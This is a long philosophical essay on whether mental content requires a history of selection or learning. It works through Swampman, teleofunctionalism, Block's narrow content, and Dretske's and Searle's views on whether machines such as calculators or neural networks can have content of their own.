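The etiological condition separates the columns of this table but not the rows, since silicon with the right history meets it and a human brain without that history does not. The "perhaps" is there because a technician's purposes might give the implant only borrowed content. *Functions and mental representation* adds a biological case less fanciful than an accidental duplicate. It describes how genetic engineers could use present knowledge to produce human-like individuals who were not products of natural selection in the sense that the theories require. These people would be made of ordinary flesh, yet a theory that counted only natural selection would imply that they represented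 nothing. The paper concludes that representation had better not depend on natural selection. A theory that also counts learning can avoid most of the difficulty, since the engineered people would start to learn at once.

Fred Dretske's theory sets a condition on a system's history but none on its material. According to Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Dretske holds that thought governs a piece of behaviour when an internal state correlates with some feature of the environment, the system learns to produce the behaviour when in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Butlin argues that AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets all three conditions. Training on labelled pictures gives it internal patterns that correlate with, for example, pictures of pandas, and makes those patterns produce the answer "panda"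 because of the correlation. Butlin concludes from this that the conditions are too weak to define an agent. Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because he thought an artificial thing could not be a product of learning, and not because he objected to silicon.

Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, argues that history even explains why such different bodies share the same organisation. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, large mouths or beaks and an ability to swoop. Selection produced these features separately in each group because all these animals catch insects in flight. Papineau thinks systems of representation are similar. Across the animal kingdom, they recognise the same thing from varying stimuli, as when a monkey identifies a leopard from different angles. They also form intermediate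 representations, such as of edges, and improve their responses through conditioning. Sophisticated eyes, for example, have evolved dozens of times. If a shared history of selection explains why these features occur together, he argues, then that history makes something a representation, much as being H2O makes something water.

This explains well why the features cluster in animals, but it's less clear that it tells us what representation is. An engineer could build the same cluster of features into a machine, and natural selection would then no longer directly explain every case. Papineau accepts that his argument depends on what the actual world contains. If many real creatures had the features without any history of selection, he says, scientists could not have concluded that selection was the essence of representation. Machines, unlike accidental duplicates such as Swampman, actually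 exist, so they could eventually become a more serious test of his argument.

A condition on history deprives functionalists of one advantage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that functionalism lets us know about other minds, because we can find out how a creature's internal states work by experimenting or asking questions, without cutting it open to see what its brain is made of. But experiments on a creature's present organisation don't directly reveal its past. The encyclopedia objects that the argument demands certainty, when most of our knowledge of other minds comes from inference. A defender of the etiological condition can likewise say that we infer a creature's history. Complex organisation hardly ever arises without selection or design, so an animal's organisation is excellent evidence that it has a suitable history.

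### If the role is not enough

One response is that a mental state requires something besides the right present role. Functionalists already accept this about remembering an event, since the event must have happened. On this view, believing that there is water in a bottle also requires a certain past. Bea's thought has the same role as Ann's, but that isn't enough to make it the same belief. Functionalism would then be true but incomplete.

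Papineau's views show how hard this position can be to state precisely. In the earlier paper he claimed only that, in the actual world, the states that fill the roles we associate with "belief" and "desire" have a history of selection. He left open how those words work. Perhaps "belief" names the kind of state that actually fills the role, in which case an unselected state that filled it would not be a belief. Or perhaps, when we imagine a different world, "belief" applies to whatever fills the role there, in which case an accidental duplicate in that world would have beliefs.

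Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied that this was hardly different from analytic functionalism, the view that our everyday concept of belief describes a causal role and picks out whichever brain states satisfy the description. This seems a fair reply to the earlier paper. If selected states merely happen to fill the belief role in humans and animals, nothing follows about whether a machine would need a history of selection to have beliefs. In 2022 Papineau gave up his neutrality. He now argues that a brain state is only the vehicle of a belief, and that believing something also involves a relation to the condition the belief is about. He identifies this relational property with having a vehicle that selection favoured for fitting the thinker's responses to that condition. On this view, a duplicate's states could fill the everyday role perfectly and still not be beliefs.

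### Roles that include the past

Another response, teleofunctionalism, keeps the claim that playing the right role is enough, but denies that a role consists only of present causal relations. It defines a mental state by what it is supposed to do. Elliott Sober defended a version in *Panglossian functionalism and the philosophy of mind* (1985), which explores what follows from analysing the mind as biologists analyse an organism's other systems. He thought that a biological notion of function answered standard criticisms of functionalism better than Putnam's machine tables did. He also warned against assuming, like Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, that everything has a purpose and serves it perfectly. William Lycan gave a fuller theory of this kind in *Consciousness* (1987), and Millikan's account of functions leads to a similar view. Teleofunctionalism doesn't itself imply a condition on history,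 because some philosophers define functions without one, but on Millikan's account a function depends on the past.

Teleofunctionalism adds a condition about history, but it also weakens the requirement that a state play its normal role now. In Butlin's example, part of a desire's function is to combine with beliefs and motivate action. Suppose a brain injury stops one of a man's desires from ever moving him to act. If a desire has to play its normal role now, he no longer has the desire. A teleofunctionalist can say that he still has it and that it is malfunctioning, just as a diseased heart that can't pump is still a heart.

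In the bus case, teleofunctionalism removes the contradiction at the first step. The function of Ann's thought is to fit her behaviour to water, and the function of Bea's is to fit hers to XYZ, because those are the liquids each learned to deal with. Their thoughts therefore have different roles, even though they currently have the same causes and effects.

Some functionalists instead extend the role beyond the body, to things such as lemons and fire engines. Block has called such roles "long-armed". Gilbert Harman's version includes a thinker's dealings with the objects she sees and handles, while Block prefers "short-armed" roles that stop at the skin. But if short-armed roles begin and end in particular kinds of nerve cell, creatures with different nervous systems can't share our beliefs, which threatens multiple realisability. Long-armed roles avoid that difficulty, and they easily distinguish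 Ann at home from Bea at home, since Ann drinks H2O and Bea drinks XYZ. On the bus, however, both women are looking at the same bottle, and both will drink from it if they are thirsty. To distinguish them there, the role has to include their past dealings with the world as well as their present ones.

### Is teleofunctionalism still functionalism?

Lycan thinks only teleological functionalism deserves to be called functionalism. In Piccinini's blog post *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles*, he objects that purely causal versions don't specify which of a state's many causal relations matter. Cummins's account does select some of them, but Lycan complains that the selection depends on the investigator's interests, whereas functionalism needs functions that are really there. Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist who commented on the post, answers that interests only determine what scientists choose to study.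 Once someone has decided to study photosynthesis, it isn't arbitrary which parts of the plant contribute to it and how. He adds that biologists discover an enzyme's function by finding out what it does in the cell, and don't need to investigate its evolution. I think Thomson's reply answers the charge that causal functions are unreal, but it doesn't explain malfunction, which was the main reason for wanting historical functions.

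There are better reasons for counting teleofunctionalism as functionalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains functionalism by comparing mental states with mousetraps and keys, which can be made of almost anything, and contrasting them with diamonds, which have to be carbon. It adds that something is a key because of what it does, could do or is supposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that functionalists often spoke of a state's "normal" or "characteristic" role, sometimes deliberately, to allow for illness and injury. It concludes that the contrast with teleofunctionalism is less stark than it looks, and that both views allow multiple realisability.

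The objection to teleofunctionalism is that it changes the subject. Critics have long argued that psychofunctionalism, which takes its roles from scientific psychology, stops being a theory of belief if the science departs too far from our everyday idea of belief. Teleofunctionalism faces a similar objection because it can deny beliefs to something that does everything we ordinarily expect of a believer. In the story of the accidental implant, the patient's new brain part restores everything his old beliefs did, so it would be absurd for him to complain that it has no evolutionary history. Papineau agrees that the role is what we care about in such cases. But he denies that we can infer from this what fills the role in the actual world, just as we can't infer the chemistry of water from a thirsty traveller's willingness to drink XYZ.

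Another objection is that a state's history adds nothing to its present causal powers, and the point of defining mental states by their roles was to explain behaviour. Papineau replies with the example of a bicycle now used as a spinning wheel. Knowing that the machine began as a bicycle would help to explain why it spins cotton so awkwardly. If you already knew all its causal powers, you would learn nothing more about its behaviour from its origin, but nobody knows all the causal powers of a mental state. The example shows that history is useful evidence about what a state will do, but a functionalist who cares only about present organisation could accept all of this and still deny that history is part of what the state is.

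Whether teleofunctionalism counts as functionalism matters less than which inferences it allows. We can still infer that a mind doesn't need neurons, but no longer that anything with the same present organisation as a thinker must be thinking the same thoughts. For many people, that second inference made functionalism exciting as a theory about machines.

### The same kind of state with a different content

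A functionalist can also define a state's role by present facts alone and deny that a belief has its content essentially. The role then makes the state a belief rather than, say, a desire, while history determines what the belief is about. On this view, Ann and Bea are in the same kind of state, but their states have different contents.

Block's two-factor theory is a developed version of this idea. One factor is a thought's conceptual role, the part of its causal role that matters to reasoning and decisions. This factor lies entirely in the head. The other connects the thought with things in the world. Block leaves open which theory explains the second factor, so an etiological theory could explain it.

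The first factor gives a thought its narrow content, the representational features people share with their counterparts on Twin Earth. Block argues for narrow content on the grounds that it explains behaviour. Suppose he and his twin each notice that their trousers are on fire, think "Luckily I am standing by a pool of water", and jump in. Their thoughts are about different liquids, but surely the same explanation covers both jumps. The tour bus provides another argument. If psychologists measured the passengers' attitudes, they would have to attribute much of the variation to a factor that made no difference to anyone's proteins, nerve connections or any other physical feature of the body. Block thinks this would go against the way psychologists explain differences between people.

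Jerry Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction" for assuming that if you take away a thought's relation to the world, what remains is still a kind of meaning. Fodor compared this to subtracting colour from redness and expecting to be left with colourless redness. Block answers that the dispute is only about words, and that he is happy to call narrow content a determinant of meaning. He has more trouble saying when two thoughts have the same conceptual role. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't, it is unclear whether they share a concept. Block admits he has no criterion, and suggests replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity.

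Narrow content doesn't make history irrelevant either. Block describes it as determining a function, in the mathematical sense, from a thinker's context to what her words refer to. He says his twin's word "water" would have referred to H2O if the twin had grown up in Block's surroundings. So for a word like "water" the relevant context includes where the thinker grew up, and a system that never grew up anywhere lacks the input that the function needs. Such a system could still have narrow content. It would have it trivially, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if narrow content is defined as whatever comes closest to content while depending only on what is inside the skin. But the system's thoughts might not be true or false of anything.

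*Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a conference paper, accepts that result and argues that a creature could have beliefs and desires without any content that could be true or false. It relies on a theory called SINBAD, which says that the cerebral cortex builds working models of the regularities in its surroundings. A model of a kitchen sink, for example, might have parts that stand for the positions of the taps and the temperature of the water. You can set the parts for the taps to match the real taps and read off how hot the water will be, which corresponds to judgement. Or you can set the part for temperature to what you want and read off where the taps ought to be, which corresponds to desire. In the brain, mechanisms in the thalamus help to switch between these two uses, and this difference in role doesn't depend on what the model represents or how it arose.

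What a model represents depends on how it arose. In the paper's example, a machine makes a mould of whatever someone puts into it and produces a small plastic copy. If someone puts in a hat, the copy is a model of that hat, because the hat was its template. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis. Likewise, the structures in an accidental duplicate's brain had no templates, so they represent nothing, although they can still work in the judging and desiring modes.

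An observer could still assign these structures a "pragmatic" content, based on what they happen to fit and how the duplicate applies them, just as a hiker might find a rock with the same shape as a friend's house and use it to work out the layout of the rooms. But this kind of content is limited. If a structure fits elms and beeches equally well, an ordinary person's history can determine that he has mistaken beliefs about elms, but nothing determines this for the duplicate.

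The position depends on SINBAD, or some theory like it, being true of the brain. It also requires us to accept that a thinker can make a judgement without judging anything to be the case. Someone who thinks that a belief must be capable of being false will say that these states only resemble beliefs. A functionalist can insist that the resemblance is what matters to psychology, but functionalism then covers much less than it seemed to at first. We could use it to establish that a machine has beliefs, but we would need the machine's history to find out what it believes.

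### Which mental states need a history?

The etiological condition applies to states insofar as they have content, so it seems not to apply to many psychological processes. Fodor's example of a functional state in psychology was the decay of memory traces, which psychologists identify by its effects on forgetting and its sensitivity to stress. A system without a suitable history could presumably have something that decayed in the same way, though on an etiological theory it wouldn't be a memory of anything.

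Conscious experience is a harder case. If pain is just a feeling with no content, a condition on content does not apply to it. But Dretske and Michael Tye defend representational theories of experience. According to *Killing the Observer*, they hold that the felt qualities of experience are non-conceptual contents, which means roughly that someone can have them without the concepts needed to describe them. A person can see a precise shade of red, for example, without any concept of that shade. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, reports Dretske's more general thesis that everything mental is representational, and that to represent is to have the function of carrying information. Dretske seems to understand functions etiologically, and if so, his thesis implies that nothing can have an experience without the right history. Tye's theory has the same consequence only if combined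 with an etiological theory of content.

Lycan's account of experience relies on history twice, once for what an experience represents and once for its function. He takes the redness in an experience of a tomato to be a quality that the experience represents the tomato as having. He explains what it is like to have the experience by its function, which he understands teleologically.

Many philosophers think that a person's experience at a given moment depends only on the body's physical state at that moment. If so, an accidental duplicate of someone looking at a tomato has a sensation of red. Presumably it then seems to the duplicate that there is something red, and this seeming appears to be a state with content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Dretske denies that experience depends only on the body's present state, and Lalor (1999) defends a similar denial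 in *Intentionality and Qualia*. Neander and Papineau instead separate consciousness from content, so that the duplicate could have the sensation without representing anything. The second reply is hard to combine with Edmund Husserl's view, which McIntyre contrasts with Dretske's in *Naturalizing Phenomenology*. Husserl took being about something to be an intrinsic feature of experience, so on his view a sensation of red would not need a history to be about something.

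Thomson's objection to Dretske is that if a duplicate without feelings behaves exactly like a person with them, feelings make no difference to behaviour. Dretske has an answer for content in general, which Butlin illustrates with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird has a visual state that correlates with red pellets. Pecking when in that state brings food, so the state comes to cause pecking. The correlation therefore helps to explain why the bird is wired to peck at red pellets, even though it adds nothing to the force on the muscles today. A duplicate bird would have the same wiring, but the correlation would not help to explain why.

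That is a reasonable account of how a belief's content can explain behaviour. It is harder to accept for pain, because someone who pulls a hand out of a fire seems to do so because of how it feels now, however their nervous system came to be wired that way. If Dretske is nevertheless right, a machine could satisfy the best functional definition of pain and feel nothing because it had the wrong history. If Neander and Papineau are right to separate consciousness from content, the same machine might be in pain but unable to believe that it was.

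## Does an accidental duplicate of a person have thoughts?

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning breaks his body down into its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

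Davidson nevertheless argued that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean anything by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts, at least to begin with. He thought Swampman would need time to build up a history of dealings with the world, but he didn't claim that an accidental or artificial thing could never think.

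Similar examples predate Swampman. Christopher Boorse used one in a 1976 article on Larry Wright's theory of functions, and Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes her own version from 1984, in which randomly moving molecules happen to form a double of the reader. Like Davidson, she concluded that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, but she was mainly concerned that it had no evolutionary past, whereas he was concerned that Swampman had no personal past.

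### An argument against the etiological condition

Many philosophers find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts, and they use the story to argue against etiological theories:

1. Swampman deliberates and answers questions just as Davidson would, so he has thoughts.
2. Swampman has no history of selection or learning.
3. Therefore, thoughts can have content without such a history.

Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, illustrates the claim that Swampman has thoughts by imagining him choosing between continuing to prowl swamps for a steady wage and trying for a riskier but more fulfilling job as a philosopher. Richmond suggests that Swampman would consider the job market and the danger that someone will automate swamp-prowling, then give a thoughtful answer.

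On the other side, Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that Swampman's states have no content. A state has content only if it can be correct or incorrect, and no standard of correctness applies to something that came into existence by accident and belongs to no lineage. Suppose that a clot blocks one of Lalor's coronary arteries and, at that moment, an accidental duplicate of him appears, clutching its chest. Lalor's heart is failing to do what natural selection favoured hearts for doing, but there is nothing that the duplicate's heart is supposed to do. We could judge the duplicate by the standards of Klingon anatomy and decide that the blocked artery is fine and the rest of the heart is faulty. By the same reasoning, nothing can be wrong with the duplicate's eyesight or beliefs.

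The example may persuade some readers of the opposite. The duplicate is in as much danger as Lalor, and it is hard to believe that nothing is wrong with it. Richmond reports a similar point from Louise Antony, that an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas. This may show only that we want to keep the duplicate alive, not that its organs have functions. But it suggests that a standard based on survival could apply to something with no past.

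### Is Swampman the same kind of thing as a person?

Millikan considers whether the dispute is only about words. William James described campers arguing about a man who circled a tree while a squirrel moved round the trunk, keeping its belly towards him. They disagreed about whether the man had gone round the squirrel. He had in one sense of "going round" but not in another, and there was nothing else to find out. Ordinary thinkers have both a particular kind of organisation and a particular kind of history, so perhaps it is equally pointless to ask whether something with only the organisation is "really" thinking.

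Millikan replies that more is at stake, because Swampman does not belong to the group that human psychology studies. She defines a real kind as a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that what we learn from some of them tends to be true of others. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs copy their genes from a common stock and selection weeds out harmful mutations. Gold is also a real kind, but its samples are alike because they have the same inner structure.

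By this definition, Swampman and Davidson belong to a real kind, since they have the same inner constitution. Anyone who examined Swampman could learn that Davidson was tall and spoke French with an accent. Davidson and the reader also belong to a real kind, the human species, but it doesn't follow that Swampman and the reader belong to one.

One could object that we can still learn about Swampman by studying people. Humans generally salivate, so Davidson probably does, so Swampman probably does too. Millikan accepts this inference but says it works only because we stipulated that Swampman is a copy of a particular human. No causal process makes Swampman resemble humans in general. If we tried to study possible swamp people as a group, we wouldn't know where the group ends, since a series of tiny changes leads from any swamp person to a swamp elephant or a swamp Eiffel Tower.

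A functionalist would attribute thoughts to anything with the right organisation, and to nothing else. Millikan answers that a functionalist definition of cognition might have many logical or mathematical consequences but no empirical ones, unless the history of a species determines what hardware carries out the functions. This seems too strong. Two systems that solve a problem in the same way may well make the same mistakes, and their shared method is a good reason for that likeness. If so, things with a common organisation could form a real kind by Millikan's own definition, although perhaps studying that kind would not tell psychologists everything they want to know about people.

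Neander compares Swampman with a swampcow, an accidental duplicate of a cow. Biologists define species by descent, so the swampcow isn't a cow, however much it looks like one. Neander thinks philosophers shouldn't overrule the biologists. If representation also depends on history, our feeling that Swampman has thoughts counts for no more than our feeling that the swampcow is a cow. Millikan agrees about species, but she thinks anyone who appeals to the biologists' definition still has to show that something depends on it.

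Shea finds this sort of reply incomplete. Humans are physical objects as well as members of a species, and if Swampman walked off a cliff he would fall just as a human would. Generalisations about falling apply to him because of what he is like now. Someone who thinks generalisations about content don't apply to him has to explain why content is like species membership and not like weight. The swampcow example has the same limitation, since a swampcow isn't a cow but would presumably give milk.

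### Who is Swampman thinking about?

Millikan has a separate argument that bases its explanation on reference. If Swampman's thoughts were about whatever he is disposed to recognise, his "wife" thoughts would be about Davidson's wife, because he would have them if he saw her.

The duplicate's actual encounters can't settle whether his thoughts are about Davidson's wife, because he might mistake her sister for her one evening in the garden. He may never encounter the objects of some of his other thoughts, such as molybdenum. So we have to consider what he would do in other situations, and Millikan asks which ones count. He wouldn't recognise Davidson's wife in a good enough disguise. If a woman in Australia happened to look just like her and moved to Berkeley, he would respond to that woman as he does to Davidson's wife.

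The natural answer is that only normal conditions count, but which conditions are normal for a particular skill depends on how its owner acquired it. Millikan, for example, has learned to tell beeches from elms in reasonable light, and other people haven't. Counting every situation that is normal for humans would include too much, because it is normal for humans to visit a magicians' convention, where their eyes deceive them. Swampman has acquired nothing, so we can't look to his past to find out which conditions are normal for him.

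This is a challenge rather than a proof, as Millikan herself says that she is putting the burden on her opponents to supply a principle. The challenge is also more convincing for some thoughts than for others. Papineau points out that we may doubt whether his duplicate could think about his wife, Rose, but that it would seem odd to deny that the duplicate could represent the wetness of the water it was standing in.

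### Papineau on what representation is

Papineau accepts that Swampman may well satisfy the everyday concept of a thinker, but still concludes that Swampman represents nothing. His theory is meant to identify what representation actually is, not to analyze the everyday concept. On that theory, Swampman only resembles a thinker, just as XYZ on Twin Earth only resembles water.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of teleosemantics have used the analogy with water and H2O in two ways. Millikan and Neander argue that a Swampman with thoughts is impossible, just as water without H2O is impossible, even if both seem easy to imagine. Papineau's earlier, more neutral position allowed that Swampman might have thoughts, since the actual world has no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up on reducing thought to something else, because if a thought could exist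 without a history of selection, being a thought can't just be having such a history. Other critics point to real organisms with new traits that selection hasn't yet had time to favour.

Schulte also doubts that a thought's history is essential to it in the way that being H2O is essential to water. All water on Earth belongs to the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the planet, but that isn't what makes it water. Being H2O is a better candidate because it explains how water behaves. A thought's history doesn't seem to explain how the thought behaves now, since Swampman's states behave in the same way without that history. Papineau replies that, as with swallows and insect-eating bats, an essence has to explain why certain features go together across a kind, not how each member comes to have them. All copies of *Moby-Dick* contain the same words because publishers copied them from the same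 original, and the paper and ink wouldn't explain why the words match.

This is a good answer to Schulte, but it won't trouble many functionalists, who wanted to know how representation works in the present. Papineau concedes that history may add little to our understanding of that.

### When could Swampman start to have thoughts?

Shea thinks Papineau concedes too much. He argues that if present facts explained behaviour just as well as historical ones, it would hardly matter that the actual world has no swamp creatures. He therefore tries to show that a system with no history lacks something. His argument covers only simple systems, such as the one that guides a reaching hand, and he allows that a swamp human's conscious thoughts might have content from the start.

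Two machines might form by chance. One, Catcher, reliably catches moving objects. The other, Misser, reliably reaches slightly to one side, and the objects glance off its hand. If success is whatever a system reliably does, both are successful. If a random change to Catcher's workings then made it behave exactly like Misser, we could say either that it was misjudging where the objects are or that it had acquired a new goal and was achieving it. Shea argues that nothing about the machine's present dispositions favours either description. Yet we need to be able to say that a system is going wrong even when it does so reliably. For example, a guided missile with the wrong information about its own location might always land a kilometre north of its target.

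Shea accepts that a swamp system has no content when it first appears, but he points out that it would soon acquire some through its own history. He imagines two swamp macaques, one that reaches for grapes and one that reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither is right or wrong. Once the first monkey has eaten some grapes, its way of reaching has helped keep it alive, and learning has reinforced that behavior. From then on, a miss counts as a failure, and misrepresentation can explain the failure. On a theory that counts only evolutionary history, a swamp system might live a long life without any content.

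Lalor reports that Neander thinks learning depends on mechanisms that already have functions, so Swampman could only "replica-learn" and would end up with replica-beliefs. Lalor himself thinks content could begin with a single act. Suppose Swampman appears just as Lalor is about to shoo away a fly, and starts to move his hand in the same way. He will soon stop if there is no fly near him, but if there is one, he will follow it with his eyes and keep waving. Lalor claims that by then Swampman's states are about the fly, but that before then they were not about anything. To support this, Lalor imagines moving Swampman from planet to planet so quickly that he never completes an act of seeing. Each planet has its own species of insect that looks just like a fly, and nothing ties Swampman's thoughts to one species rather than another.

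The cases of Catcher and Misser show that reliable behaviour isn't enough to distinguish success from failure, but they don't show that only history could distinguish them. For example, reaching for grapes might be right because it will keep the monkey alive. Shea rejects standards that look to the future, partly because almost any behaviour would be beneficial in some circumstances, and only history seems to determine which circumstances matter. But his own view has the awkward consequence that a monkey's first and tenth successful reaches for a grape could involve exactly the same brain processes, yet only the tenth would involve a representation of a grape.

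### Would scientists notice the difference?

Richmond concedes that Swampman fails as a counterexample. If representation is a scientific kind, we can't just assume that Swampman's states belong to it. Even if the best explanation of his behaviour would mention representations, that wouldn't show that he has them, since we can explain traffic by treating it as a fluid, which it isn't.

Richmond thinks we should instead use Swampman the way scientists use artificial stimuli. Researchers have found out which features of prey the visual systems of frogs and toads rely on by showing the animals crude dummies, such as cardboard worms. Nobody objects to these experiments because the dummies aren't real prey. Researchers who study brain damage reason similarly that if an animal can do a task just as well and in the same way without a certain brain area, it probably wasn't using that area.

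Richmond calls a thought experiment of this sort an illustration. Suppose a student hears physicists talk about observation and concludes that quantum mechanics depends on consciousness. We could ask him to imagine a physics laboratory that pops into existence in a universe without conscious beings. The experiments would come out the same, and physicists' explanations would fit them just as well, so the explanations don't depend on consciousness.

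Swampman is a duplicate of Davidson without his history. Richmond imagines sending the two to different neuroscience laboratories without telling the scientists which is which. Each team scans its subject's brain, tracks his eye movements, tests his memory and models how he finds his way around. Richmond sees no reason why the models of Swampman would predict his behaviour less well or be less useful to his doctors. He concludes that representational explanations of such abilities don't rely on a history of selection. Teleosemanticists themselves say that we should define representation by its role in science, so they shouldn't define it by history.

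Some people think Swampman is too silly to teach us anything about science. Millikan reports that biologists laugh at Swampman because large molecules like haemoglobin won't form if you throw the ingredients together. Richmond replies that Swampman is much more like Davidson than a cardboard cutout is like a fly.

A more serious response is that Swampman would have learned a few things by the time he reached the laboratory, and so would have a little history. Richmond answers that we can change the example so that he arrives sooner. He adds that if a morning's learning is enough, teleosemanticists have to explain why their theories mention evolution at all. The first point is harder for Shea to answer, but he can reply to the second because he treats evolution, learning and survival as separate sources of function, any of which may be enough.

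Richmond says that to defeat the argument, a teleosemanticist must name something that representational explanations in cognitive science actually aim to do and show that they would fail to do it for Swampman. Shea's work suggests explaining success and failure as a candidate. Richmond replies that scientists can describe what they are explaining without a historical notion of success. For instance, they might ask why someone reaches a place more often than he would by chance.

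But suppose that before the tests, a slight change to both men's brains makes them reach to the right of every cup. Both teams will report an error. On an etiological theory, the team with Davidson is right, and the team with Swampman is wrong if he hasn't yet had time to acquire any functions. But the second team could never discover its mistake from its data. Richmond could say that a mistake of this kind makes no difference to science. A teleosemanticist could say that the second team is judging errors by a human standard because it thinks it is studying a human. If the scientists had never seen a human and knew that their subject had formed a minute ago, they would need another reason to call the reach an error. They might say that he wants a drink and isn't getting one, but that already assigns a content to his desire.

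Richmond anticipates the objection that we can explain Swampman only because he is so like Davidson. He says the resemblance is deliberate, just as a dummy has to be enough like prey to set off the frog's normal response. That justifies using a close copy, but it doesn't explain where the standard of error comes from. His argument is convincing for explanations of how people do things, but less so for explanations of what counts as getting them wrong.

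### What Swampman proves about functionalism

The Swampman case is weak evidence if it depends on our intuition that he thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in nature anything so intricately organised is always the product of a design process such as selection, so we may be applying a habit of thought to a case it doesn't fit. Lalor observes that the intuition also fades as Swampman's surroundings become stranger. On a planet where light is too chaotic to see by and nothing resembles anything on Earth, even people who believe Swampman thinks would hesitate to say what many of his thoughts were about. Some people may think he has thoughts because they picture him as conscious, but a being might be conscious without having states that are true or false.

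The original argument also moves from Swampman's behaviour and organisation to the conclusion that he has thoughts. Without further support, this inference assumes that the right present role is enough for thought, which the etiological theorist denies. So the case can't give functionalists an independent reason to reject the etiological condition. It only makes it obvious that they can't accept that condition while also holding that present role is enough. Teleosemanticists are in a similar position, because they usually rely on their theory to deny that Swampman has thoughts.

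Richmond's version is better because it relies on how scientists explain behaviour rather than on what we would say about Swampman. It gives functionalists some support, but they still need an account of error that doesn't mention the past. The support is weaker for machines, because Swampman duplicates Davidson's neurons as well as his organisation. Even if Swampman can think, that doesn't show that something made of silicon could.

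## Can a designed machine have content of its own?

Unlike Swampman, most machines have designers, who can say what each part is supposed to do. A designed machine therefore has a history that sets a standard by which it can go wrong. The usual objection is that the standard belongs to the designers, and so does any content that depends on it.

### Original and derived content

Words on a page have only derived content, which comes from the people who use them, while a person's thoughts seem to have original content (many philosophers say "intentionality" instead of "content"). Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes how easily the distinction extends to machines. An encyclopedia has derived content, and if someone loads it into a computer that answers typed questions, it becomes more convenient but still seems to be a tool for our purposes. A chess program has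 states that represent the position on the board, but its goal of winning also seems to be one that we gave it. Dennett thinks this line of thought is persuasive but not really an argument.

His simplest example is the device in an American soft-drink machine that checks whether a coin is a quarter. A quarter puts the device into a state, Q, that we might take to mean "quarter here now". Some metal slugs also put it into Q, and we call those cases mistakes. But only the purposes of its makers and users make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters or slugs. Suppose someone takes the device to Panama, where it also accepts quarter-balboas, because for years American mints struck them from the same stock as quarters. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the device to detect quarter-balboas, Q now means "quarter-balboa here now" and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing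 inside the device has changed.

John Searle thinks that the symbols in a computer never have more than this borrowed kind of meaning. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for matching shapes. His answers are excellent, but he doesn't understand them, and Searle concludes that following a program isn't enough for understanding. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle argues more generally that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol. A voltage is a 1 or a 0 only if someone treats it as one, and whoever does so must already have original content (summarised in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*).

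If Searle is right, how a computer came to run its program makes no difference to whether it has content of its own. A computer that had learned everything it knew would lack such content, just like one that engineers had programmed line by line. Fred Dretske agreed with Searle about the computers of the 1980s, but he gave a different explanation of what they lacked, one that depends on a system's history.

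### What a calculator lacks

In *Machines and the mental* (1985), Dretske remarks that he is a thinker even though he can't speak Turkish or recognise a nasturtium, but he says computers lack something essential. He didn't want to make an exception even for arithmetic. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* quotes his warning that if a computer can so much as add, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached" and may eventually come down altogether.

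According to Dretske, a computer's behaviour does not depend on what its symbols mean. The "7" on a calculator stands for seven because people read it that way. If everyone read it as "nine", the same currents would flow through the same circuits. Dretske infers that meaning which depends on our purposes is irrelevant to what the machine itself is doing.

Dretske thinks that machines can have some kind of aboutness. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Dretske's Compass* sets out his argument that even a compass does. A compass indicates magnetic north but not the habitat of polar bears, even if they live in that direction, because moving a few bears to a zoo wouldn't move the needle. So it indicates one thing rather than another, however anyone interprets it. But indication, like information in Dretske's strict sense, can't be false. If a nearby magnet pulls the needle aside, the needle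 no longer indicates north. A compass therefore doesn't have the kind of content that a belief has, although what it has might help to explain such content.

In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, Dretske (2000) defends a version of the claim in his title and seeks to explain thought in terms of simpler things. He compares a theory of the mind to a recipe. A recipe for cake can't list a cake among the ingredients, and for the same reason a recipe for thought can't include anyone's interpretations or purposes, which rules out derived content. Indicators are allowed, but the recipe also has to explain how an indicator can be wrong and how what it indicates can affect what the system does.

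### Triggering and structuring causes

It is hard to see how content can make a difference even in people. Lockery and Stich give the example of a man who walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is one there. He also walks in because impulses from his nervous system make his muscles contract. If biology can explain every movement, the fact that his belief is about a drink seems to make no difference. Dretske compares this with putting a coin in a vending machine. The coin works because of its size and shape, not its value as money.

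Dretske's solution is to distinguish triggering causes from structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, because it sets the process off. But it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The thermostat does so because somebody connected it to the heater, which is the structuring cause. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

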